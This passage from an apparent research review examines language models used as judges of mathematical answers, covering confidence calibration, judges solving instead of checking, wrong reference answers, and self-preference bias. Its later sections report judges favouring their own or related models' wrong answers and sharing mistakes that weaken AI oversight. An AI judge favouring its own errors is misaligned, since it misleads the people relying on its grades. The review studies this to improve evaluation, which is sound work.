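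Changing the rubric had little effect. When DeepSeek-V3 switched from the expert rubric to the course rubric, it passed fewer flawed proofs but failed more sound ones (16.1%, up from 12.3%). Its d′ stayed about the same (1.42 and 1.37), as expected if only the threshold moved. Llama 4 Maverick still passed 72.1% of the flawed proofs, down from 74.8%. Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that detailed instructions can do little to fix a judge. However, the comparison is not entirely fair to the course rubric because the experts graded only with the expert one, so a judge that correctly enforced the course rubric's ban on advanced theorems could look too harsh.

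Some judges, like Sonnet on SAGE, described serious flaws in a proof and still gave it a passing or generous score. GPT-5.2 Pro gave up to half marks to submissions that contained only the problem and an error message, for including the correct problem and formatting. In the main procedure, however, the judge gave its score before explaining it, so the explanation does not show that the judge had detected the flaw when it chose the score.

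Other mistakes were clearly failures of discrimination. One abstract algebra problem asked for a proof of a false statement. Experts gave zero to submissions that did not point this out, but nearly every judge gave them 0.9. A stricter threshold is unlikely to help much with a proof that the judge rates as almost perfect.

### Confidence calibration

Some studies use "calibration" to mean adjusting a judge's strictness. Confidence calibration instead concerns whether the probabilities a judge assigns to its verdicts match how often those verdicts are right. About 70% of the verdicts that a well-calibrated judge gives with 70% confidence are correct. Calibrated probabilities would let a user directly set the threshold for accepting an answer instead of rewording the prompt. For example, if accepting a wrong answer is four times as bad as rejecting a correct one, the user should accept an answer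 only when the probability that it is correct exceeds 80%.

Researchers can obtain a judge's confidence in several ways. They can ask for a number in the prompt, which gives the stated confidence, read the token-level probability that the model assigned to the word "correct" or "incorrect" as it generated the verdict, or run the judge several times and count how often it gives the same verdict. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that researchers who use language models as judges often assume that confidence is reliable, even though checking calibration requires only a confidence score and a correctness label for each item.

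The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). A program sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence, for example 0–10%, 10–20% and so on. In each bin b, it takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy. It then averages the gaps, weighted by the number of verdicts in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|.

In an invented example, a judge gives 100 verdicts. On 60 of them, its average confidence is 95% and it is right 80% of the time. On the other 40, its average confidence is 70% and it is right 65% of the time. The ECE is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 points.

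ECE depends on how the bins are drawn, and a low ECE does not guarantee useful confidence. A judge that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help identify which verdicts to check. AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, measures how well confidence distinguishes correct verdicts from incorrect ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

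Larger models usually state their confidence more accurately. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 judges on JudgeBench, including three from the same OpenAI model family.

| Judge | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 26.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55.7% | 32.7 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 26.9% | 57.0 |

An accuracy of 27% is far below chance for a choice between two answers, so the scoring probably gave no credit when a judge changed its verdict after the order of the answers was swapped. If the models were overconfident throughout, their average stated confidence was between about 84% and 90%. The smallest model was therefore almost as confident as the largest but was right less than half as often, so its higher ECE mostly reflects its lower accuracy.

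ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, found the same advantage for larger models when 15 models answered 200 multiple-choice questions. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), where lower is better. The larger sibling did better in every family they compared. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, for example, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 0.367. But the models were answering questions, not judging answers, and the Brier score also improves when a model simply gets more answers right. There are older exceptions. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), Llama 3 8B was much less overconfident than Llama 3 70B when estimating how certain scientists were about statements on climate change.

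Token-level probabilities show no such improvement with size. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) tested the 4B, 9B and 27B versions of Qwen3.5 on checking claims and summaries against source texts. The AUROC of the verdict's token probability was between 0.32 and 0.49 in all six tests, so the models were, if anything, slightly more confident when wrong. The 27B model had the lowest value on summaries (0.325, compared with 0.373 for the 4B model). The study did not test mathematics.

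The order in which a judge writes its reply helps explain this. When the reasoning comes first, the verdict is usually fixed before the model reaches the verdict field. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) found that the token there transcribes that decision, so its probability is a poor measure of any earlier uncertainty. With GPT-4.1-mini, Qi and colleagues found that at least 99% of these probabilities were above 0.999. Asking the judge to state a probability can work better. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), stated probabilities were off by an average of 12 points across bins, compared with 27 for token probabilities.

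Newer models can still give wrong verdicts with high confidence. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-6 with JEV, a judge that returns only a decision and its probabilities. On preference questions, 25–41% of GPT-6's errors had a confidence of at least 0.9, compared with 12–21% of JEV's. A user who reviewed only low-confidence verdicts would miss these errors.

Agreement between repeated runs can identify some doubtful verdicts, but it takes more computation. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen2.5-72B ten times on each short science answer and kept only the verdicts on which enough runs agreed. As they raised the required agreement, the share of answers graded fell from 98.2% to 85.6%. Accuracy on right-or-wrong grading rose from 77.4% to 81.1%, so almost one in five of the most consistent verdicts was still wrong.

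## Do larger judges solve the problem instead of checking the answer?

Judges often solve a problem while grading it, and a mistake in their own solution can make them reject a correct answer. But there is little evidence that this is why smaller judges sometimes grade better than larger ones. Smaller judges also solve problems while grading, and most of the larger judges' mistakes are of a different kind.

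### What the hypothesis predicts

Extra ability may make a model a worse judge if it solves the problem instead of checking the answer. Suppose a judge of the bookstore problem is given the correct reference, 280, and a candidate's answer of 280. A weak model that can't reliably do the sum may compare the two numbers and accept the answer. A stronger model may add up the prices itself, get 295 by mistake, and reject the answer because it relies on its own total more than on the reference.

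If size reversals happened mainly because larger judges solve the problem instead of checking the answer, the reversals would occur mostly when the judge has a reference and only needs to match two answers. Without a reference, both judges have to find the error, and the better solver should usually grade more accurately. The larger judge's mistakes should also be mostly rejections of correct answers to problems it cannot solve, because it would accept a wrong answer only if it had made the same mistake as the candidate.

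The published counts do not show this contrast. In SLMJury, the smaller judge won 6% of the mathematical comparisons with the short token limit and 18% with the long one. In JudgeBoard, which supplied no references, the smaller judge won 11%. Qwen3-4B's lead over the 8B model on GSM-Plus in SLMJury was larger with the short limit, which leaves no room to write out a solution.

The larger judges' mistakes do not fit this explanation either. Laddha and colleagues sorted errors by type for three judges, Phi-4, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B. Each did worse than a smaller model from the same family on at least one mathematical data set, yet their errors were mostly accepting answers labelled as wrong, though faulty labels may inflate that share.

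### How judges use their own solutions

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, studied judging without a reference answer. They used GPT-4o and fourteen open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, each as both candidate and judge. The models answered 2,347 mathematical problems from eight data sets, ranging from GSM8K to olympiad problems, and about 2,100 questions on general knowledge and logical reasoning. The researchers measured a problem's difficulty by how often the fifteen models solved it in 64 attempts each. The judges then graded eight answers from each candidate to each problem, half of them correct where possible.

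Judges accepted a larger share of correct answers on easier problems, but difficulty had no consistent effect on how many wrong answers they rejected. Gupta and Joshi report that judges in this study wrongly rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest quarter.

The judges' written reasoning helps explain the pattern. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and then Bob moves a random ball back. The bags end up with the same contents if Bob picks either of the two balls that share a colour, so the probability is 2/6, or 1/3. Qwen2.5-3B answered 1/3. GPT-4o, as the judge, also counted two favourable outcomes out of six, but then gave 1/5 as the correct answer and rejected the solution.

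Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini search GPT-4o's reasoning for such mistakes, and it found them in 39.1% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems. Faulty solving is therefore a major cause of wrongful rejections, but it may not account for most of them.

A judge that grades multiple-choice questions by comparing each answer with its own can do worse than guessing. If there are three options and the judge always picks a wrong one, it will reject every correct answer. It will also accept about half of the wrong answers, because they match its own. Its class-balanced accuracy is then about 25%. Zhou and colleagues give this as the reason judges scored below 50% on hard logic questions.

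The results for wrong answers show that judges do not always rely on their own solutions. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical answers from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Both figures cover the same problems, so difficulty does not explain the drop. A judge that compared each answer with its own would accept a wrong answer only if the two matched. Qwen2.5-72B probably often followed the candidate's argument and accepted it instead.

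Weaker candidates made this harder by contradicting themselves or getting basic arithmetic wrong. In a problem about adding two random primes, Llama 3.1 8B wrote that the sum is odd if exactly one of them is 2. It then treated the sum in that case as even and concluded that the sum is always even. Stronger candidates' wrong solutions were more coherent.

Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, tested the link between solving and judging one question at a time. Eleven judges graded answers from three candidates on 21 tasks, with 100 questions per task. Let G be 1 if the judge solved the question itself, J be 1 if it graded the candidate correctly, and A be 1 if the candidate was right. The partial correlation between solving and judging removes the influence of the candidate's correctness:

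r(G, J | A) = (r_GJ − r_GA × r_JA) / √((1 − r_GA²)(1 − r_JA²)).

This correction matters because judges tend to accept answers. On easy questions, both the judge and the candidate are usually right, so a judge that accepts everything would appear to grade best on the questions it can solve. After the correction, solving and judging were only weakly correlated. Giving each judge its own answer as a reference raised that correlation by 0.35 on average. If the judges had already been grading by their own answers, the reference should have made little difference.

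In that study, the smallest Gemma 3 model had the highest F1 score on MMLU-Pro questions that the judge itself got wrong, which looks like the predicted reversal. It scored 54.9, compared with 46.8 for the 12B model and 43.6 for the 27B model. F1 combines the TPR with the share of accepted answers that are correct. But each model was scored on a different set of questions, and those the 27B model got wrong were probably harder. Fewer of the candidates' answers to them would then have been correct, which lowers F1 even when the grading is equally good.

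### When a better solver is not a better judge

In Zhou and colleagues' study, models that solved more problems also judged more accurately when averaged over all problems, as the hypothesis predicts for grading without a reference. The relationship was nearly linear on problems of medium difficulty but weaker on the easiest and hardest ones.

Of the mathematical problems that the models solved in only 20–30% of attempts, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both had a class-balanced accuracy of about 70% as judges. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all the problems that the models solved in at least 90% of attempts, but their accuracy as judges on those problems differed by about ten points. Zhou and colleagues suggest that some models can solve a problem but still miss a subtle error in someone else's solution.

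In these cases, being better at solving the problems stops helping the judge, but it does not make the judge worse. The study came closest to a reversal on the logical reasoning questions, where Qwen2.5-7B rejected a larger share of the strongest candidate's wrong answers than GPT-4o did. GPT-4o still had slightly higher class-balanced accuracy because it accepted more of the correct answers.

### Proofs with and without a reference solution

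Naik and colleagues tested six judges on olympiad proofs without a reference. Four were open models (GPT-OSS-20B and 120B, Qwen3.5-35B and 122B) and two were frontier models (GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). Class-balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini. The open models were also less consistent, giving the same verdict in all three runs up to 25% less often than the frontier models.

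The open models' main weakness was leniency. They accepted flawed proofs 13.3 percentage points more often than the frontier models did, while the two groups' rates of rejecting sound proofs differed by only 1.1 points. In one case, GPT-OSS-120B repeated an invalid combination of inequalities from a proof and approved the proof. In another, it supplied a justification that the proof lacked and accepted the proof as complete. The second mistake is a form of solving instead of checking, but here it made a smaller judge too lenient. Naik and colleagues found both kinds of mistake in all the models.

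One of their remedies used this habit by telling the judge to repair the proof and then reject it if the repairs were more than trivial. Claude Code, a programming agent, found this prompt and eleven other specialised ones by trial and error. At least one of the twelve led GPT-OSS-120B to the actual error in 137 of 140 flawed proofs. Many of the prompts were too strict to use alone, so the researchers built a second set and accepted a proof only if at least 8 of 12 calls approved it. This raised Qwen3.5-35B's class-balanced accuracy on ProofBench from 75.5% to 85.2%. Much of the original gap therefore seems to come from how the smaller models checked proofs, rather than from mathematics they could not do.

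When judges also have a reference solution, the gap may disappear, as it did for the best cheap judges in Grayzel's study. Grayzel suggests that the reference replaced work the judge would otherwise have had to do. Grayzel and Naik and colleagues both used proofs from IMO-GradingBench and tested GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but their prompts and measures of accuracy differed. In their main analysis, Naik and colleagues counted only a perfect 7 as correct, while Grayzel also passed proofs with a 6. Neither study gave the same judges the same proofs with and without a reference.

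Even if the reference closed the gap, that would show only that it helps weaker judges more, not that it harms stronger ones. And it doesn't always help weaker judges more. In the olympiad study by Ospanov and colleagues, only the larger of the two untrained Qwen3.5 judges benefited.

References can also help a judge that can solve the problem. *REFGRADER* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia et al., 2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade olympiad proofs from 0 to 7 without a reference. On proofs from MathArena, only 32% of its grades were within one point of the human grade, compared with 56% if it had always given the most common grade. The judge was too generous to weak and partly correct proofs. Mahdavi and colleagues argue that solving the problem by another method is not enough to assign partial credit, because that credit depends on how far the candidate's own approach could lead.

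Their remedy starts with correct solutions from an online forum. The model groups them by approach and picks the group closest to the candidate's proof. It then breaks a solution from that group into its main steps, divides seven points among them, and looks for errors in the proof and contradictions with the reference. This method produced grades closer to the human ones. The study did not compare judges of different sizes, but it shows how a reference can help a judge follow the candidate's argument instead of its own.

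### When the reference is wrong

Giving a judge a wrong reference answer shows whether it grades by the reference or by its own knowledge. *Judging Against the Reference* tested this on factual questions with thirteen judges, including several groups of models from the same family. The researchers replaced each correct reference with a wrong one and told the judge to grade against the reference it was given. To follow that instruction, the judge had to accept answers that matched the wrong reference and reject the true answer.

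The table shows results for SciQ, a set of science questions, with wrong references taken at random from other questions with the same type of answer.

| Judge | Accuracy, correct reference | Accuracy, wrong reference | True answers accepted against the wrong reference | Answers rejected despite matching the wrong reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.5% | 57.2% | 4% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 95.0% | 45.7% | 32% | 77% |
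| Qwen2.5-72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 77% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B | 99.1% | 54.7% | 9% | 82% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 16% | 85% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning version | 98.3% | 58.3% | 76% | 7% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 25% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.2% | 44.2% | 52% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 97.6% | 56.5% | 13% | 74% |

The Qwen2.5 results partly support the hypothesis, because the larger the model, the more often it accepted a true answer that contradicted the reference. But the Llama models and the reasoning versions of Qwen3 show the opposite pattern, and GPT-5 followed the wrong reference almost perfectly, with 95.3% accuracy. Even for Qwen2.5, the pattern depends on the questions. On two of the other three data sets, a random wrong reference lowered the 72B model's accuracy less than the 7B model's, and on the third it lowered both by about the same amount.

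Accuracy also fell as the Qwen2.5 models got larger when they were given the correct reference, even though this made grading a simple matching task. The 72B model accepted 14.5% of the wrong answers, compared with 0.8% for the 7B model. Leniency is the better explanation, since the models' reliance on their own answers cannot account for this. The researchers kept only wrong answers that no judge believed, so both the reference and the 72B model's own knowledge should have led it to reject them.

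Random replacements can be absurd. One gave the number of University of California campuses as 126, when there are 10. With plausible wrong references, the three Qwen2.5 models lost only 15 to 17 points on SciQ, and size made almost no difference. Asking GPT-4o to reason before its verdict increased its loss from 49 to 66 points with random references but reduced it from 22 to 18 with plausible ones. In all 50 sampled cases where reasoning turned a right verdict into a wrong one, the judge relied on its own knowledge over the random reference.

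Judges of physics answers were more likely to follow a false reference. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) tested five frontier models on marking answers to 1,151 school and textbook questions. The models were given no solution, the official solution or a false one. The official solution made their marks more accurate, and the false one made them less accurate because the models followed it. They still ranked the answers in much the same order as human markers did. The models came from five different developers, so the study does not isolate the effect of size.

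*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) examines whether judges notice that a document is out of date. It concludes that how far a model follows such a signal depends on the task and the signal's form. A false physics solution may be more persuasive than a random name or number. Gupta and Joshi report that larger judges are not reliably harder to mislead.

### Could larger judges simply write too much?

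A larger judge could also grade worse than a smaller one because it writes more and makes mistakes along the way, even if it does not prefer its own answer to the reference. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) found evidence of this when models solve problems. It tested 31 models, most of them from older generations, on 1,485 problems from five data sets. Models with up to 10 billion parameters did better on average than models with at least 70 billion on 115 problems (7.7%), while the larger models did better on 715. On GSM8K, the smaller models did better on 13 of 300 problems.

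Hakim then reran seven models on the 115 problems and told them to answer briefly, in fewer than 50 words for mathematics. The larger models' median response fell from 197 tokens to 78, and their accuracy rose by 26.3 points, from 40.2%. The smaller models' accuracy fell by 3.1 points, from 84.4%. On the GSM8K problems, a 13.1-point lead for the smaller models became a 7.7-point lead for the larger ones.

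The experiment probably overstates the benefit of brevity. Hakim chose the 115 problems because the larger models had done badly on them, so almost any change of prompt would likely improve their results. Running the same test on problems where the larger models had done better would show how much of the gain came from this selection. The GSM8K result also comes from only 13 problems.

Larger judges may grade worse because they over-elaborate, solving the problem instead of checking the answer. The results in SLMJury give this explanation mixed support. Phi-4 fell behind Phi-4-mini on GSM8K and GSM-Plus only when it had room to write, as the explanation predicts. But Qwen3-4B's lead over the 8B model was larger when the judges were limited to ten tokens, which is too few to over-elaborate.

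### A test with three references

Researchers could separate these explanations by having judges of different sizes from the same model family grade the same answers with a correct reference, no reference and a deliberately wrong reference. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B would be a good pair, as would Phi-4-mini and Phi-4. Each judge should first attempt every problem in a separate session, so that the researchers know which ones it can solve.

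Suppose we instruct a judge to grade the bookstore problem against a wrong reference, 295, and three candidates answer 280, 295 and 115.

| What the judge relies on | 280 (true answer) | 295 (same as the wrong reference) | 115 (also wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reference | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| Its own correct solution | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| The candidate's argument, if convincing | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

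The wrong reference should be plausible, such as a mistake another model made, with a worked solution that leads to it. The judge should also be told to follow the reference. Otherwise, a judge that accepts 280 has arguably graded correctly, since real answer keys contain mistakes too.

Three results together would support the hypothesis. First, the larger judge would grade more accurately than a smaller one from the same model family when given no reference answer, but less accurately when given a correct one. Second, its extra errors with the correct reference would mostly be rejections of correct answers to problems it had failed to solve. Third, when given a wrong reference, it would grade by its own answer more often than the smaller judge would.

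Running each condition with both a short and a long token limit would help test whether the larger judge does worse because it writes too much. That would be the more likely cause if the judge did worse only with the long limit and also misgraded answers to problems it had solved correctly. If it did worse even with a ten-token limit, neither writing too much nor solving the problem would explain the result well, and the researchers should look at strictness or the gold labels instead.

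The test needs a large sample because it compares two gaps between the siblings, one measured with a reference and one without. If the two gaps are about equally uncertain and their errors are independent, the standard error of their difference is about 1.4 times that of either gap. Detecting that difference therefore takes about twice as many problems as detecting a single gap of the same size.

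## Do judges favour their own answers or those of similar models?

Some judges favour their own wrong answers, and larger models seem to do so more than smaller ones. But most of the bias that early studies measured disappears when researchers compare how a judge grades its own mistakes with how it grades other models' mistakes. The remaining bias could make a smaller judge grade better than a larger one from the same family if the larger one wrote most of the graded answers, but no published study has shown this.

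### Separating bias from deserved preference

A judge that picks its own answer may be right. If one model solves 90% of a set of problems and a rival solves 50%, a perfect judge will usually prefer the first model's answers, even if that model is the judge. How often a judge picks its own answers therefore depends on how well it solves the problems as well as on any bias towards itself.

In an early study, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng tested models on news summaries and reported that the better a model was at recognising its own text, the more it favoured that text. But a summary has no single correct form, so it is hard to tell when the preference was undeserved.

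In mathematics, gold labels show which answers are wrong, so self-preference can be measured as the share of its own wrong answers that a judge accepts, minus the share of other models' wrong answers that it accepts. For example, if a judge accepts 40 of its own 100 wrong answers and 30 of 100 wrong answers that other models gave to the same problems, its self-preference is 10 percentage points. The remaining 30 points of its 40% acceptance rate are ordinary leniency or poor checking.

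Without gold labels, researchers can have different judges assess the same answer. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, compares the rank an answer gets from the model that wrote it with the average rank it gets from outside judges. This also excludes any preference justified by the answer's quality, provided the outside judges are a reasonable guide to that quality.

### Preferring one's own wrong answer

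*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used problems with checkable answers: 500 competition problems from MATH, 1,000 questions from MMLU and a set of programming tasks. Eleven judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, each compared their own answers with those of seven other models. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as a tie. The study measured accuracy and bias only on pairs with exactly one correct answer.

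Models that solved more problems were usually better judges (the correlation was 0.80 in mathematics), and strong models were mostly right when they picked their own answers. When their own answers were wrong, however, stronger models picked them more often than weaker models did. Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own wrong answer to a correct one 86% of the time in mathematics, compared with 57% for the 7B model.

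The 86% is less reliable than it looks because it is an unweighted average over the seven opponents. The rate was 100% against five of them, 53% against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral-Small. Some of the 100% rates probably come from very few questions, since a 72B model seldom fails a problem that a 1B model solves.

### Comparing equally wrong answers

A judge that could not solve a problem may be fooled by any wrong answer to it, not only its own. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by pairing the same correct answer with either the judge's own wrong answer or another model's wrong answer to the same question. They measured how much more probability the judge gave to its own wrong answer than to the other model's.

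They reran four earlier studies this way, with 37,448 comparisons in all. Only 10.4% of the self-preference in those studies exceeded the new baseline. The table compares their mathematics results with those of Chen and colleagues.

| Judge | Judging accuracy (Chen) | Own wrong answer preferred (Chen) | Excess over other models' wrong answers, in points (Roytburg) | Judge's wrong answers (Roytburg) |
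|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.1% | 57.5% | −1.5 | 71 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.7% | 56.9% | +9.4 | 29 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 73.8% | 59.5% | −2.8 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 90.6% | 71.0% | +12.4 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 92.4% | 86.2% | +20.0 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.9% | 29.5% | −4.7 | 129 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78.2% | 39.4% | −2.1 | 73 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 66.8% | 56.5% | −1.6 | 106 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 63.6% | +1.4 | 99 |

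Only the 32B and 72B Qwen models show a significant excess in mathematics. The 72B model's result would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for the eleven judges tested, but it comes from just 20 wrong answers. The Llama and Gemma judges treated their own mistakes much as they treated other models' mistakes.

The link with size is clearer on MMLU, where the excess rose with each increase in model size in the Qwen2.5 family, from 2.8 points at 3B to 19.3 at 72B. In the Llama family, it rose from −12.6 points for the 3B model to +23.3 for Llama 3.3 70B. Larger judges therefore seem to favour their own wrong answers more strongly, although they make fewer mistakes.

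The control changed two other results. On the news summaries from the 2024 study, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured their own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points *less* than other models' inferior summaries. GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior. Chen and colleagues had found that reasoning before the verdict reduced the bias, for example from 57% to 19% for Qwen2.5-7B in mathematics. Against the new baseline, reasoning had no consistent benefit and often made the Qwen models more biased.

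Another model's wrong answer may be more obviously wrong than the judge's own, so Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only replacements with the same wrong answer as the judge's, and then only replacements from models of similar ability. Both versions gave similar results, with more uncertainty.

### Single answers and model families

The judges in these studies compared pairs of answers, but most marking of mathematics grades one answer at a time. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 models solve problems from nine data sets and grade one another's answers as correct or incorrect. They grouped the results by whether the judge and candidate were the same model, different models from the same family, or models from different families. Judges that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own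 family than weaker solvers did, but slightly fewer from other families.

This is weaker evidence of bias than it seems. Zhou and colleagues found that stronger models' mistakes are harder for any judge to spot. When a strong judge grades its own answers, all the mistakes it sees are of this kind. Larger models still judged more accurately in all the groups, so the study doesn't show that smaller models are generally better judges.

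Evidence on newer models is mixed. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, found no strong leniency among its frontier judges toward models from their own families. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that handle images as well as text. In nine of twelve pairings of different Qwen-based models, the judge favoured the related model. If each pairing were a coin toss, nine or more of the twelve would show such favouritism about 7% of the time.

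Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models on open-ended questions. They paired answers of nearly equal quality and subtracted a baseline taken from comparisons that did not involve the judge's own answers. More capable models were often no less biased toward their own answers. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers' quality, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points out of 10. But the two scorers differed by 0.54 points on a typical answer, so some of the "equal" pairs were probably unequal.

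### Recognition, familiarity and shared mistakes

A judge might favour its own answers because it recognises its own style, as the 2024 study of summaries suggested. It might instead favour any text it finds predictable, including text it didn't write, as Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri proposed in 2024. Or it may accept a mistake because it would make the same one.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) provides evidence against the idea that judges favour their own answers because they are familiar. In its first experiment, judges graded selections that they or other models had made. Each judge's own selections should have been the most familiar to it, but self-preference was not significant after controlling for the quality of the selections and the judge's severity. This experiment provides little evidence about whether judges recognise their own writing style,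 because the selections did not contain it. In the second experiment, labels naming the judge or another model as the author changed the scores of identical material, so evaluators should hide the candidate's name from the judge.

There is more evidence that shared mistakes bias judges. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) measured the similarity between models' answers, adjusting for the agreement expected from high accuracy alone. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to them (an average correlation of 0.84), and the link remained significant after controlling for the candidate's accuracy. It was stronger for judges with fewer than 32 billion parameters than for larger ones. Lu and colleagues likewise found that judges accepted more wrong answers from candidates whose solutions resembled their own, even when the judge and candidate came from different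 model families.

If models share mistakes, adding more judges brings little new information. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven families on 1,000 items where the judge had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The gold label was the majority view of 100 people. For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, they are worth about

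k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent judges would be expected to produce less than one such case.

Some of those items may have had doubtful labels, which would make all the judges seem wrong at once. That can't easily explain the whole result, because the nine judges were again worth about two votes on RewardBench, where the labels are more objective. Neither test was mainly about mathematics, so the exact number may be different for mathematics.

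Choosing judges from different developers did little to reduce shared errors. Errors had a correlation of about 0.44 within model families and 0.39 across them, and the highest correlation, 0.60, was between two models from different developers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A judge from another developer cannot favour its own answers, but it may still miss the same mistakes.

### The stronger candidate's wrong answer

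A judge may also favour a model from outside its own family. In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, eight judges assessed pairs of solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH and AQUA-RAT, a multiple-choice test. When exactly one solution in a pair was correct, the judges' accuracy sometimes approached 100% if that solution came from the model that solved more problems overall, but was often below 20% if it came from the weaker model.

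The researchers suspected that strong models write more convincingly. They trained a simple classifier on stylistic features, such as sequences of parts of speech, and it correctly predicted 70% to 75% of the judges' verdicts. They took this as a sign that judges rely largely on style instead of following the reasoning.

That conclusion goes somewhat too far. Strong models write differently and get more answers right, so style would partly predict a judge's verdicts even if the judge ignored it. There is also a selection effect, because a problem that the stronger candidate fails and the weaker one solves may mislead the judge too. A better test would be to rewrite both solutions in the same style without changing the mathematics. If style is the cause, judges should then choose the stronger candidate's wrong solution less often.

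### How the choice of candidates could reverse a ranking

A judge's bias toward its own mistakes affects its score only if the test contains its own answers. If the larger of two sibling models wrote most of the answers, this bias mainly affects the larger model's score as a judge. Separating each judge's results by the model that wrote the answers shows this. The table below does so with invented counts of the wrong answers each judge rejected.

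| | Larger sibling's answers (120 wrong) | Smaller sibling's answers (20 wrong) | Unrelated model's answers (60 wrong) | All 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger judge | 60 (50%) | 16 (80%) | 48 (80%) | 124 (62%) |
| Smaller judge | 84 (70%) | 10 (50%) | 42 (70%) | 136 (68%) |

The smaller judge rejects more wrong answers overall, but the larger judge's rejection rate is 10 percentage points higher on the unrelated model's wrong answers. If both judges accept 95% of correct answers, class-balanced accuracy over the whole test is 81.5% for the smaller judge and 78.5% for the larger one. On the unrelated model's answers, it is 82.5% for the smaller judge and 87.5% for the larger one.

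The table also helps separate self-preference from difficulty. The larger judge rejects its own mistakes 30 points less often than the unrelated model's, but the smaller judge rejects those same two sets of mistakes at the same rate, so the larger judge's mistakes are not unusually hard to spot in general. The smaller judge is also lenient toward its own mistakes, but it wrote only 20 of the wrong answers, so this barely affects its total.

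Leaving aside the smaller sibling's answers, let t be the larger judge's lead in rejecting the unrelated model's mistakes, s the drop in its rejection rate on its own mistakes, and w the share of the wrong answers that it wrote. If the smaller judge treats both candidates alike, then

measured lead = t − ws.

Here t is 10 points and s is 30 points, so the smaller judge does better when the larger one wrote more than a third of the wrong answers.

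To check for this, evaluators should leave out all answers from the judges' own family and recompute both scores. If the smaller judge still leads, self-preference cannot be the main cause. If the order changes, self-preference is a plausible explanation, although shared mistakes within the family would have the same effect. The remaining sample also has to be large enough. In the example, the larger judge leads on the unrelated model's answers by only six out of 60, which could easily be chance. Collecting new answers from several unrelated models would be better than relying on what is left.

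### Do published reversals fit this explanation?

Self-preference has little support as an explanation for the known cases in which a smaller model judges better than a larger one. Chen and colleagues found one such case in mathematics, where Qwen2.5-7B judged more accurately than the 14B model (82.7% against 73.8%). The two models preferred their own wrong answers about equally often, and the 14B model showed no excess self-preference in the test by Roytburg and colleagues. The 14B model did worst relative to the 7B model on pairs with answers from Llama 3.2 1B (63% against 96%). In most of those pairs, the correct answer must have been the judge's own, so the 14B model apparently favoured itself too little. It may have changed its verdict when the answers swapped places, which would have produced a tie that counted as a mistake. The two judges also graded different pairs, because every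 pair included the judge's own answer.

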